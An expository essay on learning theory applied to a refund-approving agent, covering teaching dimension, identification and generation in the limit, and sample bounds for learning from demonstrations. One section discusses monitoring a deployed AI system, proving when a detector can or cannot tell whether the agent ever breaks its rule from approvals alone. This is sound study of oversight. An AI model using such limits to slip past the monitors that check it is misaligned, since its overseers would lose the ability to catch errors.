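Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how few labelled cases a helpful teacher needs to identify a rule. For each rule in a class, they take the smallest set of labelled cases that fits only that rule. The *teaching dimension* is the size of this set for the rule that needs the most cases. For lists of conditions on 30 attributes, the method above never needs more than 31 cases.

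To prevent collusion, the cases must work for any learner that chooses a rule fitting them all. Without this requirement, the teacher and learner could number the 34,281 short lists in advance, and the 30 answers in a single request would be more than enough to encode a list's number.

Some very simple rules are hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns consider a class made up of a base rule and its one-exception variants, as in the earlier example where the base rule is to approve everything. This class has a VC dimension of 1. The owner can teach a one-exception rule by showing the agent only the exception. But to teach "approve everything", the owner must show the agent all 1,073,741,824 kinds, because any kind left out might be an exception. Removing that rule from the class lowers the teaching dimension to 1. Examples are a poor way to convey that a rule has no exceptions, which the owner could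 state in one sentence.

Any set of questions that identifies a rule could also serve as a lesson, so the best teacher never needs more cases than the best questioner. An owner who approves only one kind of request can teach this with one example, while a questioner may need a billion questions to find it. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys eight measures related to how many questions a class of rules requires.

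Each case contradicts some of the rival rules, and the teacher wants the fewest cases that together contradict them all. Goldman and Kearns show that finding these cases is equivalent to the *minimum set cover* problem, which is NP-hard in general. A real owner also doesn't know which rivals the agent is considering. Five cases that rule out every rival list of conditions may still be consistent with many rules based on point scores, if the agent is considering those too.

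### What the choice of examples reveals

Goldman and Kearns's learner uses only the labels. A learner that also considers how somebody came to choose these cases can often conclude more.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used a number game to study how people infer a rule from a few examples. A player sees a few whole numbers from 1 to 100 that satisfy a hidden rule, then judges which other numbers satisfy it. After seeing 2, 8, 16 and 64, people tend to guess that the rule is "powers of two", although "even numbers" also fits.

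Suppose somebody drew the four examples at random from the numbers that satisfy the rule. If the rule is powers of two, there are six such numbers from 2 to 64, so each has a 1/6 chance on each draw. If the rule is even numbers, there are 50 up to 100, so the chance is 1/50. The four examples therefore favour powers of two by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. This is Tenenbaum's *size principle*. Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, gives the probability of m examples under a rule that they fit as (1/size)^m, where size is the number of cases the rule covers.

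The advantage disappears if somebody drew the numbers without regard to the rule and only then checked which ones satisfied it. In that case the examples don't favour either rule, because both would label all four numbers "yes".

The way cases are chosen also matters in the shop. Suppose the agent sees ten approved requests, all for unopened packages, and has to infer whether "unopened" is a condition. If the ten are a random sample of everything the owner approves, and half of the requests that meet the other conditions involve opened packages, the evidence favours the condition by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If a clerk instead took ten requests from the shelf of unopened returns and the owner approved them all, the same labels provide no evidence about whether the owner would approve opened packages.

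A learner that judged rules only by size would memorize its examples. The rule "exactly 2, 8, 16 and 64" covers four numbers and powers of two covers six, so the four examples favor the narrower rule by (6/4)^4, or about 5 to 1. A learner prefers powers of two only if its prior gives that rule more than five times the weight of the narrower one. Muggleton writes this trade-off as a score to minimize, sz(H) + m ln g(H), where sz(H) is minus the logarithm of the prior weight of rule H, m is the number of examples, and g(H), the rule's *generality*, is the chance that a random case satisfies it. The second term matters more as m grows, so a narrow rule that takes longer to describe can eventually overtake a simpler, broader one.

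Muggleton also derives a bound for learning from a single positive example, such as the puzzle in which "alice" becomes "ECILA" and the reader has to transform "bert". The expected error is at most 4.66 times the generality of the true rule, so it is below 5% if at most 1% of cases satisfy the rule. However, a learner that accepted only exact copies of its example would also meet this bound, erring on less than 1% of cases without learning anything about reversing words.

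### Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher

If the agent knows that the owner chose the examples to teach it, two are enough to convey any list of conditions. The owner shows two approved requests that differ on everything irrelevant, and the agent concludes that whatever they have in common is required. An agent that ignores the owner's intention would still be considering eight lists after these two examples and would also need the three refusals.

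If the two requests were instead drawn at random from the shop's ordinary approvals, and all kinds were equally common, they would agree on about 13 or 14 of the 27 irrelevant attributes. The agent would mistake all of these for conditions, and on average it would approve only about one in 2,400 of the requests that the owner would approve. Wrongly assuming that a teacher chose the cases is therefore a much worse mistake here than failing to recognize a teacher, which only means that the agent needs three extra cases.

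Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared these two mistakes in general. A *literal* person pursues their own objective, while a *pedagogic* person behaves so as to inform a learner. A learner is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is watching. In Milli and Dragan's illustration, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees somebody on the pavement. A literal robot should then put the probability that grass is off limits at 2/3. A pedagogic robot is certain of it, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person was literal.

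Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where both sides share the same payoff, a pedagogic learner watching a literal person never does better than a literal learner watching a pedagogic person. Replacing the pedagogic learner in the first pair with a literal one can't reduce the payoff, because a literal learner is by definition the best response to a literal person. Then replacing the literal person with a pedagogic one can't reduce it either, because a pedagogic person by definition serves a literal learner at least as well as a literal person does. The theorem doesn't imply that a learner should always be literal, since the best pairing of all is a pedagogic person with a pedagogic learner.

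They then tested the ranking on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. The participants moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with the first group than the literal learner did with the second. More surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, but this difference was not statistically significant.

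Part of the explanation may be that not everyone who sets out to teach does so in the way the pedagogic model describes. That model was the better description for only 70% of the participants in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic learner would still have been more accurate than the literal learner, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

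A model that predicts people better may not fix this. Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of its teachers brought no improvement. They also constructed a small example in which the better predictor is worse for inferring the objective. Its advantage comes from predicting behaviour that would reveal the objective under either model, and it does worse on ambiguous behaviour, where the learner needs the model most.

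Reading examples literally is the safer default for an agent that doesn't know who is supplying them. There is only weak evidence that literal reading is also better when the examples come from people who are trying to teach it.

### Feedback with reasons and corrections

A more informative answer can reduce the number of cases the agent needs as much as a better choice of cases does. Suppose a customer returns a pair of worn shoes, and the agent considers all 34,281 lists of at most three conditions for approving a return. If the owner says only "refuse", the agent can rule out the 4,526 lists whose conditions this return meets, which leaves 29,755. If the owner adds "because the customer had worn them", the agent knows that "unworn" is on the list, and only 1,683 lists remain.

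When the owner gives reasons like this, the agent can start by approving everything and add each condition the owner gives. It adds only conditions on the owner's list, so its only possible mistake is approving something the owner would reject, and it learns a new condition from each one. If the owner has three conditions, the agent makes at most three mistakes, compared with up to 15 when the owner gives only the right verdict.

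Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) developed a general theory of such feedback in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In each round the agent tries an action and receives a message, but it never sees the action's reward. Each hypothesis about the task determines a reward for every action and what messages to expect. The agent has a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with a message about an action.

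The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how difficult it is to learn from feedback messages. An action depends on earlier actions if any two hypotheses that remain indistinguishable after feedback on those actions assign it nearly the same reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on the ones before it. If it is low, the agent soon runs out of actions whose rewards it can't predict from earlier feedback.

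Suppose the agent has to learn a ten-step procedure for processing returns, with eight options for each step and only one correct sequence. There are 8^10 possible sequences, which is again 1,073,741,824. The table gives Xu and colleagues' upper bounds for L steps with S options each, then a direct count for this procedure.

| Owner's reply to a wrong attempt | Dimension, up to a constant | Most wrong attempts for the ten steps |
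|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | S^L | 1,073,741,823 |
| Which step is the first mistake | S × L | 70 |
| The first mistake and its correction | L | 10 |
| The whole correct procedure | 1 | 1 |

If the owner says only "wrong", each failed attempt rules out a single sequence. If the owner points to the first mistake, the agent knows that every earlier step is right and can rule out one option for the faulty step. With seven wrong options at each of ten steps, it makes at most 70 wrong attempts. If the owner corrects the mistake, the agent immediately knows the right option for that step. If the owner instead marks every step right or wrong, the agent makes at most seven wrong attempts, because it can test a new option at every unsettled step in the same attempt.

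The penalty for a bare score is this severe because the agent learns almost nothing until it finds the right sequence by itself. Learners do much better when they receive the correct final answer for each random case. Even with the intermediate steps hidden, the number of examples needed by the systems that Hanneke and colleagues studied grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

Xu and colleagues prove that, by the dimension they use to measure difficulty, language feedback is never harder to learn from than a reward, provided that the messages distinguish any two hypotheses that assign different rewards. But a task with a high dimension can still be easy. If the owner always names a best action and the rewards of the other actions could be anything, the dimension is infinite, yet the agent can act perfectly after one message.

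The learning algorithm HELiX keeps the hypotheses that fit all the messages so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest possible reward under any remaining hypothesis. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, now an old model, earned more reward than the same model with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The algorithm's guarantee doesn't carry over to this version, because the language model proposed the hypotheses and scored the actions.

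The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be among the candidates and the verifier to be right on average, so it can hold despite occasional misreadings but not systematic ones. For example, if the owner says "worn" and means worn outdoors, an agent that takes it to include trying the shoes on at home will discard the true rule after the first explanation. A refusal without an explanation would have left the true rule among the 29,755 remaining candidates.

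## Learning from approved behaviour alone

Refusals did much of the work in the earlier examples, but many records contain none. A shop may keep files only on the refunds it paid. Suppose the agent has such a log and is considering three rules, each broader than the one before:

- approve if the customer has a receipt, the purchase is less than 30 days old and the item is unworn
- approve if the customer has a receipt and the purchase is less than 30 days old
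- approve if the customer has a receipt

Approvals can show that a rule is too narrow, but never that it is too broad. If the owner follows the middle rule, the log will eventually include a worn pair of shoes, which eliminates the narrowest rule. The log will never eliminate the broadest rule, because every refund the owner approves comes with a receipt. Even "approve everything" fits any log of approvals.

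An agent learning from a log of approved behaviour can't rely on what is missing from the log unless it knows how the log was made. For example, a log of approved returns may contain no old purchases only because nobody asked to return one.

The agent can respond by guessing the narrowest rule that fits. This works well for lists of conditions. The agent requires everything that the approved requests have in common, and drops accidental conditions as more approvals come in. Because its list always includes the owner's real conditions, it also fits the refusals that the agent never saw. The earlier bound of about 719 random requests therefore still applies, even though the agent sees only the approvals among them. Guessing narrowly fails when the class contains a broad rule and infinitely many narrower rules within it.

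### Identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could ever succeed from positive examples, however many it took. He defined success through a game in which an adversary picks a rule from a list that the learner knows. The list may be infinite as long as every rule has a numbered place on it, which makes the class of rules *countable*. The adversary then shows the learner cases that the rule accepts, one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually show every one. After each case the learner guesses the rule. It *identifies* the rule *in the limit* if, from some point on, every guess is correct. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right, and it need not know when it has succeeded.

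Gold proved that a learner can identify the correct rule from any countable class of rules if the adversary shows it every case, acceptable or not, with the correct label. Learners fail on some very simple classes if they see only acceptable cases.

Thirty yes/no attributes can't show this difference, because a complete log would contain every approved kind of request. So suppose each request also has an order number and an age in days, and either can be any positive whole number. The order number never affects the verdict, but it lets every rule approve infinitely many requests. If the owner has a deadline of some number of days, the agent can guess that the deadline is the age of the oldest request approved so far. Once the log includes a request whose age equals the deadline, the guess is right and stays right.

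Now add one more possibility, that the owner has no deadline. An adversary can defeat any learner on this larger class:

1. The adversary shows requests that are one day old until the agent guesses a one-day deadline. The agent must guess this eventually, because that may be the real rule.
2. The adversary then includes requests that are two days old until the agent guesses a two-day deadline.
3. It continues in this way for every age, taking care to leave out no order number.

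Every possible request eventually appears, so the owner has no deadline, but the agent has guessed a wrong deadline infinitely many times.

Angluin (1980) found exactly which classes of rules can be identified from positive examples. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) restates her condition that each rule must have a *tell-tale set*, which is a finite set of cases that the rule approves but that no strictly narrower rule in the class approves in full. A single approved request that is 30 days old is a tell-tale set for a 30-day deadline, because any deadline that allows it must be at least 30 days. "No deadline" has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of requests has an oldest member. If that request is 400 days old, a 400-day deadline also approves the whole set.

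A finite class of rules always passes the test, but passing doesn't limit how many examples the learner needs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) show this in *Language Generation in the Limit* with two rules, which correspond here to a 30-day deadline and no deadline. The agent can guess the 30-day deadline until it sees an approval beyond 30 days, and it will eventually be right in either case. But after any number of approvals within 30 days, either rule could still be the real one.

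### Producing acceptable cases without knowing the rule

In this two-rule example, the agent can immediately name a new acceptable case: any request within 30 days, since both rules approve it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the general task *generation in the limit*. The adversary plays as before, but the learner names an unseen case instead of a rule, and it succeeds if all its cases are acceptable from some point on. They prove that one algorithm achieves this for every countable class whose rules each approve infinitely many cases, including the classes for which identification is impossible.

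Sometimes the learner can pick a case that every rule consistent with the examples so far approves. Suppose each rule is an evenly spaced sequence of whole numbers that either runs upwards from a starting point or extends in both directions. No learner can identify the sequence in the limit, but after seeing 7 and 12, a learner can safely name 17, 22 and so on. For finite classes, Kleinberg and Mullainathan use this idea to prove that a fixed number of distinct examples is always enough for generation.

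For infinite classes, there may be no unseen case that the learner can be sure of. If somebody could have added any finite set of stray numbers to the sequence, every number seen so far may be a stray, so no unseen number is certain to belong. The learner has to guess, using a method that eventually stops producing errors.

A learner that tries the rules in order until one fails may get stuck on a rule that is too broad, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm looks for *critical* rules. A rule is critical if it fits the log and each case it approves is also approved by every earlier rule on the list that fits. At step t, the learner considers the first t rules, takes the last critical one and names an unseen case that it approves.

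Suppose the list begins as follows, and the owner follows rule 3:

| Position | Approve if | Critical at the start | Critical after an undamaged item is approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | receipt | yes | yes |
| 2 | receipt, damaged | yes | no longer fits |
| 3 | receipt, under 30 days | no | yes |
| 4 | receipt, under 30 days, unworn | no | yes |

At the start, the agent picks rule 2 from these four rules and may name a damaged, year-old item, which the owner would refuse. One approved request for an undamaged item eliminates rule 2. The agent then picks rule 4, and everything it names is acceptable because rule 4 is narrower than the owner's rule. If the log later includes a worn item, that eliminates rule 4 too, and the agent picks rule 3 or some narrower rule further down the list.

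The same holds in general. Every rule ahead of the owner's in the list either approves everything the owner's rule approves or misses some case, which eventually appears in the log and rules it out. Only finitely many rules are ahead, so the owner's rule eventually becomes critical and stays critical. The agent never finds out which critical rule is the owner's, but it doesn't need to, because any critical rule further down the list approves only cases that the owner's rule also approves.

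This safety comes with a loss of variety. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the algorithm may generate from an ever smaller part of the acceptable set, which they compare to *mode collapse*, where a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. Karbasi and colleagues report that later papers found generation with breadth to be inherently harder, and in some cases as hard as identification.

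The result helps most when the system chooses what to produce. An agent that selects orders for a goodwill refund can stay with cases like those in the log, but one that works through a queue has to handle whatever customers send. If a customer asks for a refund after 90 days and the latest refund in the log was at 41 days, being able to name an acceptable 20-day request isn't enough to decide whether to approve this one.

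### Monitoring a deployed system

Someone monitoring the agent also needs to know whether it ever breaks the rule. Karbasi and colleagues study this problem as *hallucination detection*. Their work concerns true statements, but the mathematics applies equally to acceptable decisions. The detector receives the log one case at a time and can also check whether the model would produce any particular case. At each step it reports whether all the model's possible outputs are acceptable. It succeeds if its reports are eventually always correct, for any rule in the class and any model.

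Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists for a class of rules exactly when a learner can identify the rules in that class from positive examples. Suppose the deployed agent approves requests of any age. It is within bounds only if the owner has no deadline, so the detector would have to determine whether a deadline exists. No detector can do this from approvals alone if the owner might have any deadline or none.

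A detector can run an identifier on the log and compare the model with the identifier's current guess. At step t, the detector goes through the first t cases in a fixed list of all possible cases and raises an alarm if the model would produce one that the guess forbids. From some step on, the guess is right. If the model would produce any unacceptable case, the search eventually reaches one, and the alarm stays on once the guess is also right. Otherwise, the alarm stays off once the guess is right.

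A detector can also be converted into a learner. For each candidate rule, the learner applies the detector to a hypothetical agent that approves exactly what the rule approves. Using the log, the learner eventually eliminates every rule that misses something the owner approves, and the detector eventually flags every rule that approves something the owner would refuse. A learner that names the first rule on its list to pass both tests therefore settles on the owner's rule.

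Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a class in which each rule accepts the multiples of one whole number. They state that no detector exists for this class, which is a mistake, although it doesn't affect their theorem. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale set for the multiples of 6, because any rule in the class that accepts 6 also accepts all its multiples. A learner can guess the rule that accepts the multiples of the smallest number seen so far, so their theorem implies that a detector exists.

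Detection becomes possible if the record also includes cases labelled unacceptable. Suppose every possible case eventually appears with its correct label. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of the cases labelled unacceptable so far, and raises an alarm if it would. Any unacceptable case the model would produce eventually appears in the record and triggers the alarm. This works for every countable class of candidate rules, and the method doesn't use the list of those rules.

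In practice, this means testing the agent on known bad cases. A developer can easily check whether the refund agent would approve a given request by running the agent in a test environment. It is much harder to tell whether a system that writes free text would ever produce a particular sentence. An alarm is conclusive if the labels are correct, but the absence of an alarm means only that the agent has passed every bad case so far.

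An auditor who sees only approvals is worse off. If "approve everything" is among the candidate rules, an auditor who flags a decision only when every surviving rule forbids it will never flag anything. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples are necessary for reliable detection, and that this supports training methods based on human feedback. The theorem justifies the first claim only for classes without tell-tale sets. It supports current training methods more weakly, because the positive result assumes that every unacceptable output eventually gets a label, which no team of human raters can provide.

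### Pairs known to disagree

Some records give information about refusals without identifying the refused cases. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of cases in which exactly one is acceptable, with no indication of which. For example, a shop might disclose that two requests got different verdicts without disclosing either verdict. Such a pair carries less information than an ordered comparison, which also identifies the better option.

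Every case the owner approves must eventually appear in some pair. Li and colleagues prove that a learner can then identify the rule in the limit if and only if the class meets two conditions:

- Every rule has a tell-tale set, just as for positive examples.
- Whenever neither of two rules contains the other, the two together approve every possible case, and at least one case satisfies both.

The rules must cover every case because an adversary could otherwise choose pairs that fit both rules. It would pair requests that both rules approve with requests that both refuse, and requests that only one approves with requests that only the other approves. Under either rule, the two requests in each pair get different verdicts. If the rules cover every case, no request is refused by both, so any pair containing a request that both approve contradicts at least one rule.

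Two rules that share no cases fail for a simpler reason. Suppose one rule approves only even order numbers and the other only odd ones. A single approved request shows which rule is right, but the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on fit both rules, however many are given, because each pair contains one even and one odd number.

This requirement excludes most ordinary refund policies. "Unopened" and "has a receipt" both refuse an opened item without a receipt, so an adversary can keep them indistinguishable. The same is true of any two lists of conditions where neither contains the other. A list with at least one condition refuses at least half of all kinds of request. Two such lists can therefore together approve every kind of request only if they are exact opposites, such as "opened" and "unopened", and then no request satisfies both.

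When the data has no errors and every rule approves some cases and refuses others, a learner can identify the rule from pairs only if it could also do so from positive examples. With a few errors, pairs can be enough where positive examples aren't. Suppose the owner approves every kind of request except one, and the agent has to find the exception. A log of approvals that may contain one mistake could list every kind of request. That log fits every possible exception equally well, so no learner could tell which one is right.

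In a record of pairs, every correct pair contains the exception, because the exception is the only kind the owner refuses. The agent can count how many pairs each kind is missing from and choose the kind with the lowest count. Li and colleagues give an example in which the exception is number 3 and the pairs are {3, 0}, {3, 1}, {0, 4}, {3, 2}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}, of which {0, 4} is wrong. Number 3 is missing from only one pair, while every other number is missing from at least four. This method eventually finds the exception despite any finite number of wrong pairs, even if the agent doesn't know how many there are.

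Pairs are not always more robust. For any fixed number of errors, Li and colleagues also construct a class that a learner can identify from positive examples with that many errors, but not from pairs, even if every pair is correct. Tolerating up to k wrong pairs requires stricter versions of both conditions. Rules that don't contain each other must share at least 2k+1 cases, and any narrower rule must miss at least 2k+1 cases in the tell-tale set. Each of these cases forces an error under one of the two rules, and an adversary can split 2k errors so that each rule has only k, which is within the limit.

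If the number of wrong pairs can grow without limit, no learner can separate any two rules. This holds even if the number grows like log log n, which is only about 3 after a billion pairs. The adversary almost always repeats one pair that fits both rules, and shows informative pairs only when it is allowed another error. Li and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped draft and check much of the mathematics on corrupted data. They checked the proofs themselves, with additional machine checks, and the argument about the single exception is short enough for a reader to verify.

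### Complete logs and unlimited time

Eventual success can be a very weak guarantee. An auditor could assume that the owner forbids each request until it appears in the log. Because the log is complete, this auditor will eventually be right about any single request, but may be wrong about it for the first billion entries. Of these guarantees, only Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result on generation for finite classes sets a number of examples after which the learner must be right. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled refusals a reliable detector needs.

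A real log is also incomplete. It covers only the requests customers made, so if nobody returned a gift card last year, it provides no evidence about how to handle gift card returns. This weakens the positive results much more than the negative ones, because if an agent with unlimited computing power can't identify the rule from a complete, error-free log, it can't identify it from part of that log either.

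The adversarial order is a pessimistic assumption, since customers don't coordinate their returns to confuse the agent. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results carry over to data generated at random, so the adversary isn't the only source of the difficulty. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, presents the limitations of Gold's definition as motivation for the model Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s, which underlies the earlier guarantees for random examples. Researchers have also proved guarantees of this kind for demonstrations, where the learner sees one acceptable answer to each question.

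## Learning from demonstrations when many answers are acceptable

So far the refund agent has had two possible answers, and exactly one was right for each request. Suppose it can also offer store credit, a replacement or a partial refund. When a parcel arrives late, the owner may be happy with a full refund, store credit or a replacement. A log of a trusted clerk's work shows only the answer the clerk chose, not whether the others were also acceptable.

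In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what an agent can learn from such a log, with language models in mind. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer trains a model on prompts that each come with a good answer. The model then has to produce any one correct answer to a new prompt. A maths question, for example, can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in approach or wording.

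A *policy* is a way of choosing an answer to each request, possibly at random. A reward function scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a policy's *value* is its average score over the stream of requests. If every score is 0 or 1, the reward function is a standard for which answers are acceptable, and the value is the fraction of requests that get an acceptable answer. Using only the log and never seeing a score, the agent must, with probability at least 1−δ, find a policy whose value is no more than ε below the clerk's.

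### Simple habits or a simple standard

The agent again needs an assumption to generalize from logged requests to new ones. Under the *demonstrator-class assumption*, the clerk's policy belongs to a small, known set of policies, Π. Under the *reward-class assumption*, the owner's reward function belongs to a small, known set, R, and the clerk can choose among the acceptable answers in any way.

Suppose the shop gets ten kinds of request, and the owner accepts three answers to each. For each kind, a clerk might use only one of the three answers, use two equally often, or use all three equally often. That makes seven possible habits for each kind of request, so 7^10, or 282,475,249, policies fit the owner's single standard. If the clerk can also favour some answers over others, there are infinitely many.

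Conversely, any set of possible clerks can be turned into a set of standards. Each clerk is given an artificial standard that allows exactly the answers that clerk ever gives, so there are no more standards than clerks. If the real clerk never gives an unacceptable answer, an agent that meets that clerk's artificial standard also meets the owner's real one. Any method that works for every small set of standards therefore works for every small set of faultless clerks, which is why Joshi and colleagues call the reward-class assumption the weaker one when demonstrations are optimal. The argument fails for a clerk who makes mistakes, because the artificial standard would allow the mistakes.

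For refunds, it seems safer to assume a simple standard, because an owner's policy might fit on one page, while the log mixes the habits of several clerks on different shifts. That assumption is less clearly safer for a task like writing a good apology letter, where describing what makes a letter good may be as hard as describing how a particular clerk writes.

### How maximum likelihood fails

*Maximum likelihood*, the usual objective of supervised fine-tuning, means choosing the policy that makes the logged answers most probable. It works well when the set of possible clerks is small. For a faultless clerk, the agent's value falls short by at most 6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m after m demonstrations, so with 1,000 possible clerks about 1,270 demonstrations are enough at ε = δ = 0.05. The agent achieves this by imitating the clerk's probability of giving each answer.

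Now suppose the agent assumes only that the owner has one of two standards. Under "cash only", a cash refund is the only acceptable answer to any request. Under "cash or credit", store credit is also acceptable. The owner's standard is "cash only", and the clerk always refunds in cash.

A policy could refund in cash for every request in the log and offer store credit for every other request. It would give each logged answer a probability of 1, so no policy could have a higher likelihood. It would also satisfy the rule "cash or credit", which no number of cash refunds can rule out. But if only cash were acceptable, and the log covered 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 different, equally common requests, the policy would be wrong 99% of the time. A longer log doesn't solve the problem, because for any length, the requests could be varied enough to make the policy this bad.

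"Always refund in cash" has exactly the same likelihood, so the objective can't distinguish an excellent policy from a terrible one. This doesn't mean training would produce the terrible one. A neural network trained on this log would very probably learn to refund in cash every time, but because of its inductive biases rather than the objective.

One possible fix is to allow only one policy per standard, which chooses evenly among all the answers the standard allows, so that there are only as many policies as standards. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail too. Suppose the agent has to send a letter of apology, and the clerk always sends the same template. Standard A allows the template and 99 other letters. Standard B, which is the owner's standard, allows the template and 100 letters that A does not allow.

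Choosing evenly among the acceptable letters produces the template with probability 1/100 under A and 1/101 under B, so maximum likelihood picks A. After 1,000 such letters, the likelihood favours A by about 21,000 to 1. The agent then chooses evenly among A's 100 letters, 99 of which the owner would reject.

This inference uses the size principle from the number game, which favours the smallest set of answers that fits the examples, but that principle assumes the examples were drawn at random. The clerk picks a favourite letter, so we can't tell from the log how many others the owner would accept.

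Each version of maximum likelihood would have handled the other's example. The repaired version assumes an even choice among acceptable answers, which makes a run of cash refunds unlikely under "cash or credit", so it settles on "cash only". The unrepaired version would copy the template. The theorems cover only these two natural versions, so they don't rule out other uses of likelihood.

### Learning without knowing which answers were wrong

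The agent could instead give the answer that the largest number of remaining standards allow for each request, then discard any standard that forbids the clerk's answer. With yes/no labels, following the majority worked because each mistake eliminated at least half of the candidates. Here a mistake may eliminate very few, since a standard that allows the agent's wrong answer may also allow the clerk's.

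Suppose the owner accepts only store credit, and there are 1,000 other candidate standards and 500 kinds of request. All 1,000 allow cash for every request. They also allow store credit, except that a different two of them forbid it on each kind of request. On the first request, cash gets 1,000 votes and store credit gets 999, so the agent wrongly pays cash. The clerk's answer, store credit, eliminates only the two standards that forbid it. Cash then wins the next vote by 998 to 997, and the agent makes 500 mistakes in all, one on each kind of request. The number of mistakes can therefore grow in proportion to the number of standards.

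Joshi and colleagues fix this with a change to the weights of the votes:

1. Every standard starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each request, the agent gives the answer with the greatest total weight behind it.
3. The agent sees the clerk's answer and sets the weight of every standard that forbids it to zero.
4. The agent doubles the weight of every standard that allows the clerk's answer but forbids the agent's own. Other weights stay the same.

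In the example, the owner's real standard is the only one that forbids cash. Its weight goes from 1 to 2 after the first mistake and to 4 after a second. At that weight, store credit wins every later vote, so the agent makes at most two mistakes instead of 500.

The proof that this always works shows that the total weight never rises above its starting value, |R|. Doubling adds the weight of the standards that allow the clerk's answer and forbid the agent's. Setting weights to zero removes at least the weight of those that allow the agent's answer and forbid the clerk's. No other answer was allowed by standards with a greater total weight than the agent's, so the amount removed is at least the amount added.

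Whenever the agent gives an unacceptable answer, the owner's real standard forbids that answer and allows the clerk's, so the weight of that standard doubles. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M. This can't exceed the total weight, which is at most |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With 34,281 candidate standards, the number of lists of at most three conditions, the agent makes at most 15 mistakes. An agent that followed the majority and heard the right verdict after every decision had the same limit, even though this agent never finds out which of its answers were wrong.

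The limit on mistakes also determines how many demonstrations are enough. The agent goes through the log once and saves a copy of its policy before each of the m entries. For each new request, it picks one of these copies at random and gives that copy's answer. If the requests in the log are an independent random sample of the stream, the copies' average error rate is at most log₂|R|/m in expectation, so log₂|R|/ε demonstrations are enough to make this expected rate at most ε. With a limit of 15 mistakes and ε = 0.05, that is 300 demonstrations. A guarantee that holds with probability 1−δ adds a term proportional to log(1/δ)/ε and has larger constants, which raise the number for this class to several thousand.

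This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, so it is the same whether the owner would accept three letters or a trillion. It also holds if the clerk changes habits from day to day or chooses answers based on earlier ones, as long as every answer is acceptable.

### When the clerk makes mistakes

Setting weights to zero is dangerous if the clerk can make mistakes, because one bad answer would permanently eliminate the owner's real standard. The general version of the algorithm instead lowers and raises weights by smaller factors, depending on how far the clerk's answer and the agent's answer each fall short of the best available answer.

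Let Δ be the gap between the best possible value and the clerk's. Up to constants, and leaving out the terms for δ, the number of demonstrations needed is then

log|R|/ε + Δ·log|R|/ε²

The extra term is Δ/ε times the original one. If the clerk gets 10% of requests wrong and the agent has to come within one percentage point of the clerk's accuracy, the extra term is ten times the original. The agent is still only trying to match the clerk, so if the clerk is right 90% of the time, the agent is guaranteed to be right at least 89% of the time.

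A 2007 method by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire already keeps weights over possible rewards. Joshi and colleagues believe it can be adapted to this setting, where it would need a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² however good the clerk is. The newer algorithm needs fewer when the clerk is nearly faultless.

### Offering more than one answer

The 1/ε² term disappears if the agent can return two or more answers and somebody picks the best. Programmers often evaluate code-writing models this way and call the measure *pass@k*, where k is the number of answers. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) compares the best of the agent's k answers with the clerk's single answer.

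The simplest example has one kind of request and two possible answers, cash and store credit. The owner accepts only one of them, and the clerk gives the right one with probability 1/2 + 2ε. At ε = 0.01, the clerk is right 52% of the time and the agent needs to be right 51% of the time. Guessing at random would be right only 50% of the time, so the agent has to work out which answer the clerk slightly favours. This takes about 1,700 demonstrations for 95% confidence. At ε = 0.001 it takes about 170,000, because the number grows with 1/ε². An agent that can give two answers offers both cash and store credit, so it is right every time without looking at the demonstrations.

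Part of the difficulty in this tiny example comes from requiring high confidence. An agent that memorized one randomly chosen log entry and always gave that answer would match the clerk on average across possible logs. But it would be wrong about every request in 48% of cases, and the guarantee allows failure in only 5%.

Chakraborty and Ma prove that the advantage is general. Their agent chooses its k answers one at a time, each time taking the answer that adds the most weight from standards that don't allow any of its earlier choices. After seeing the clerk's answer, it updates the weights:

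- If a standard allows the clerk's answer but none of the agent's, its weight goes up by a factor of 1 + k/4.
- If a standard allows at least one of the agent's answers but not the clerk's, its weight goes down by a factor of 3/4.

Each of the k choices captures at least as much new weight as the clerk's answer would have. The standards in the second group therefore together weigh at least k times as much as those in the first, so the total weight again never rises.

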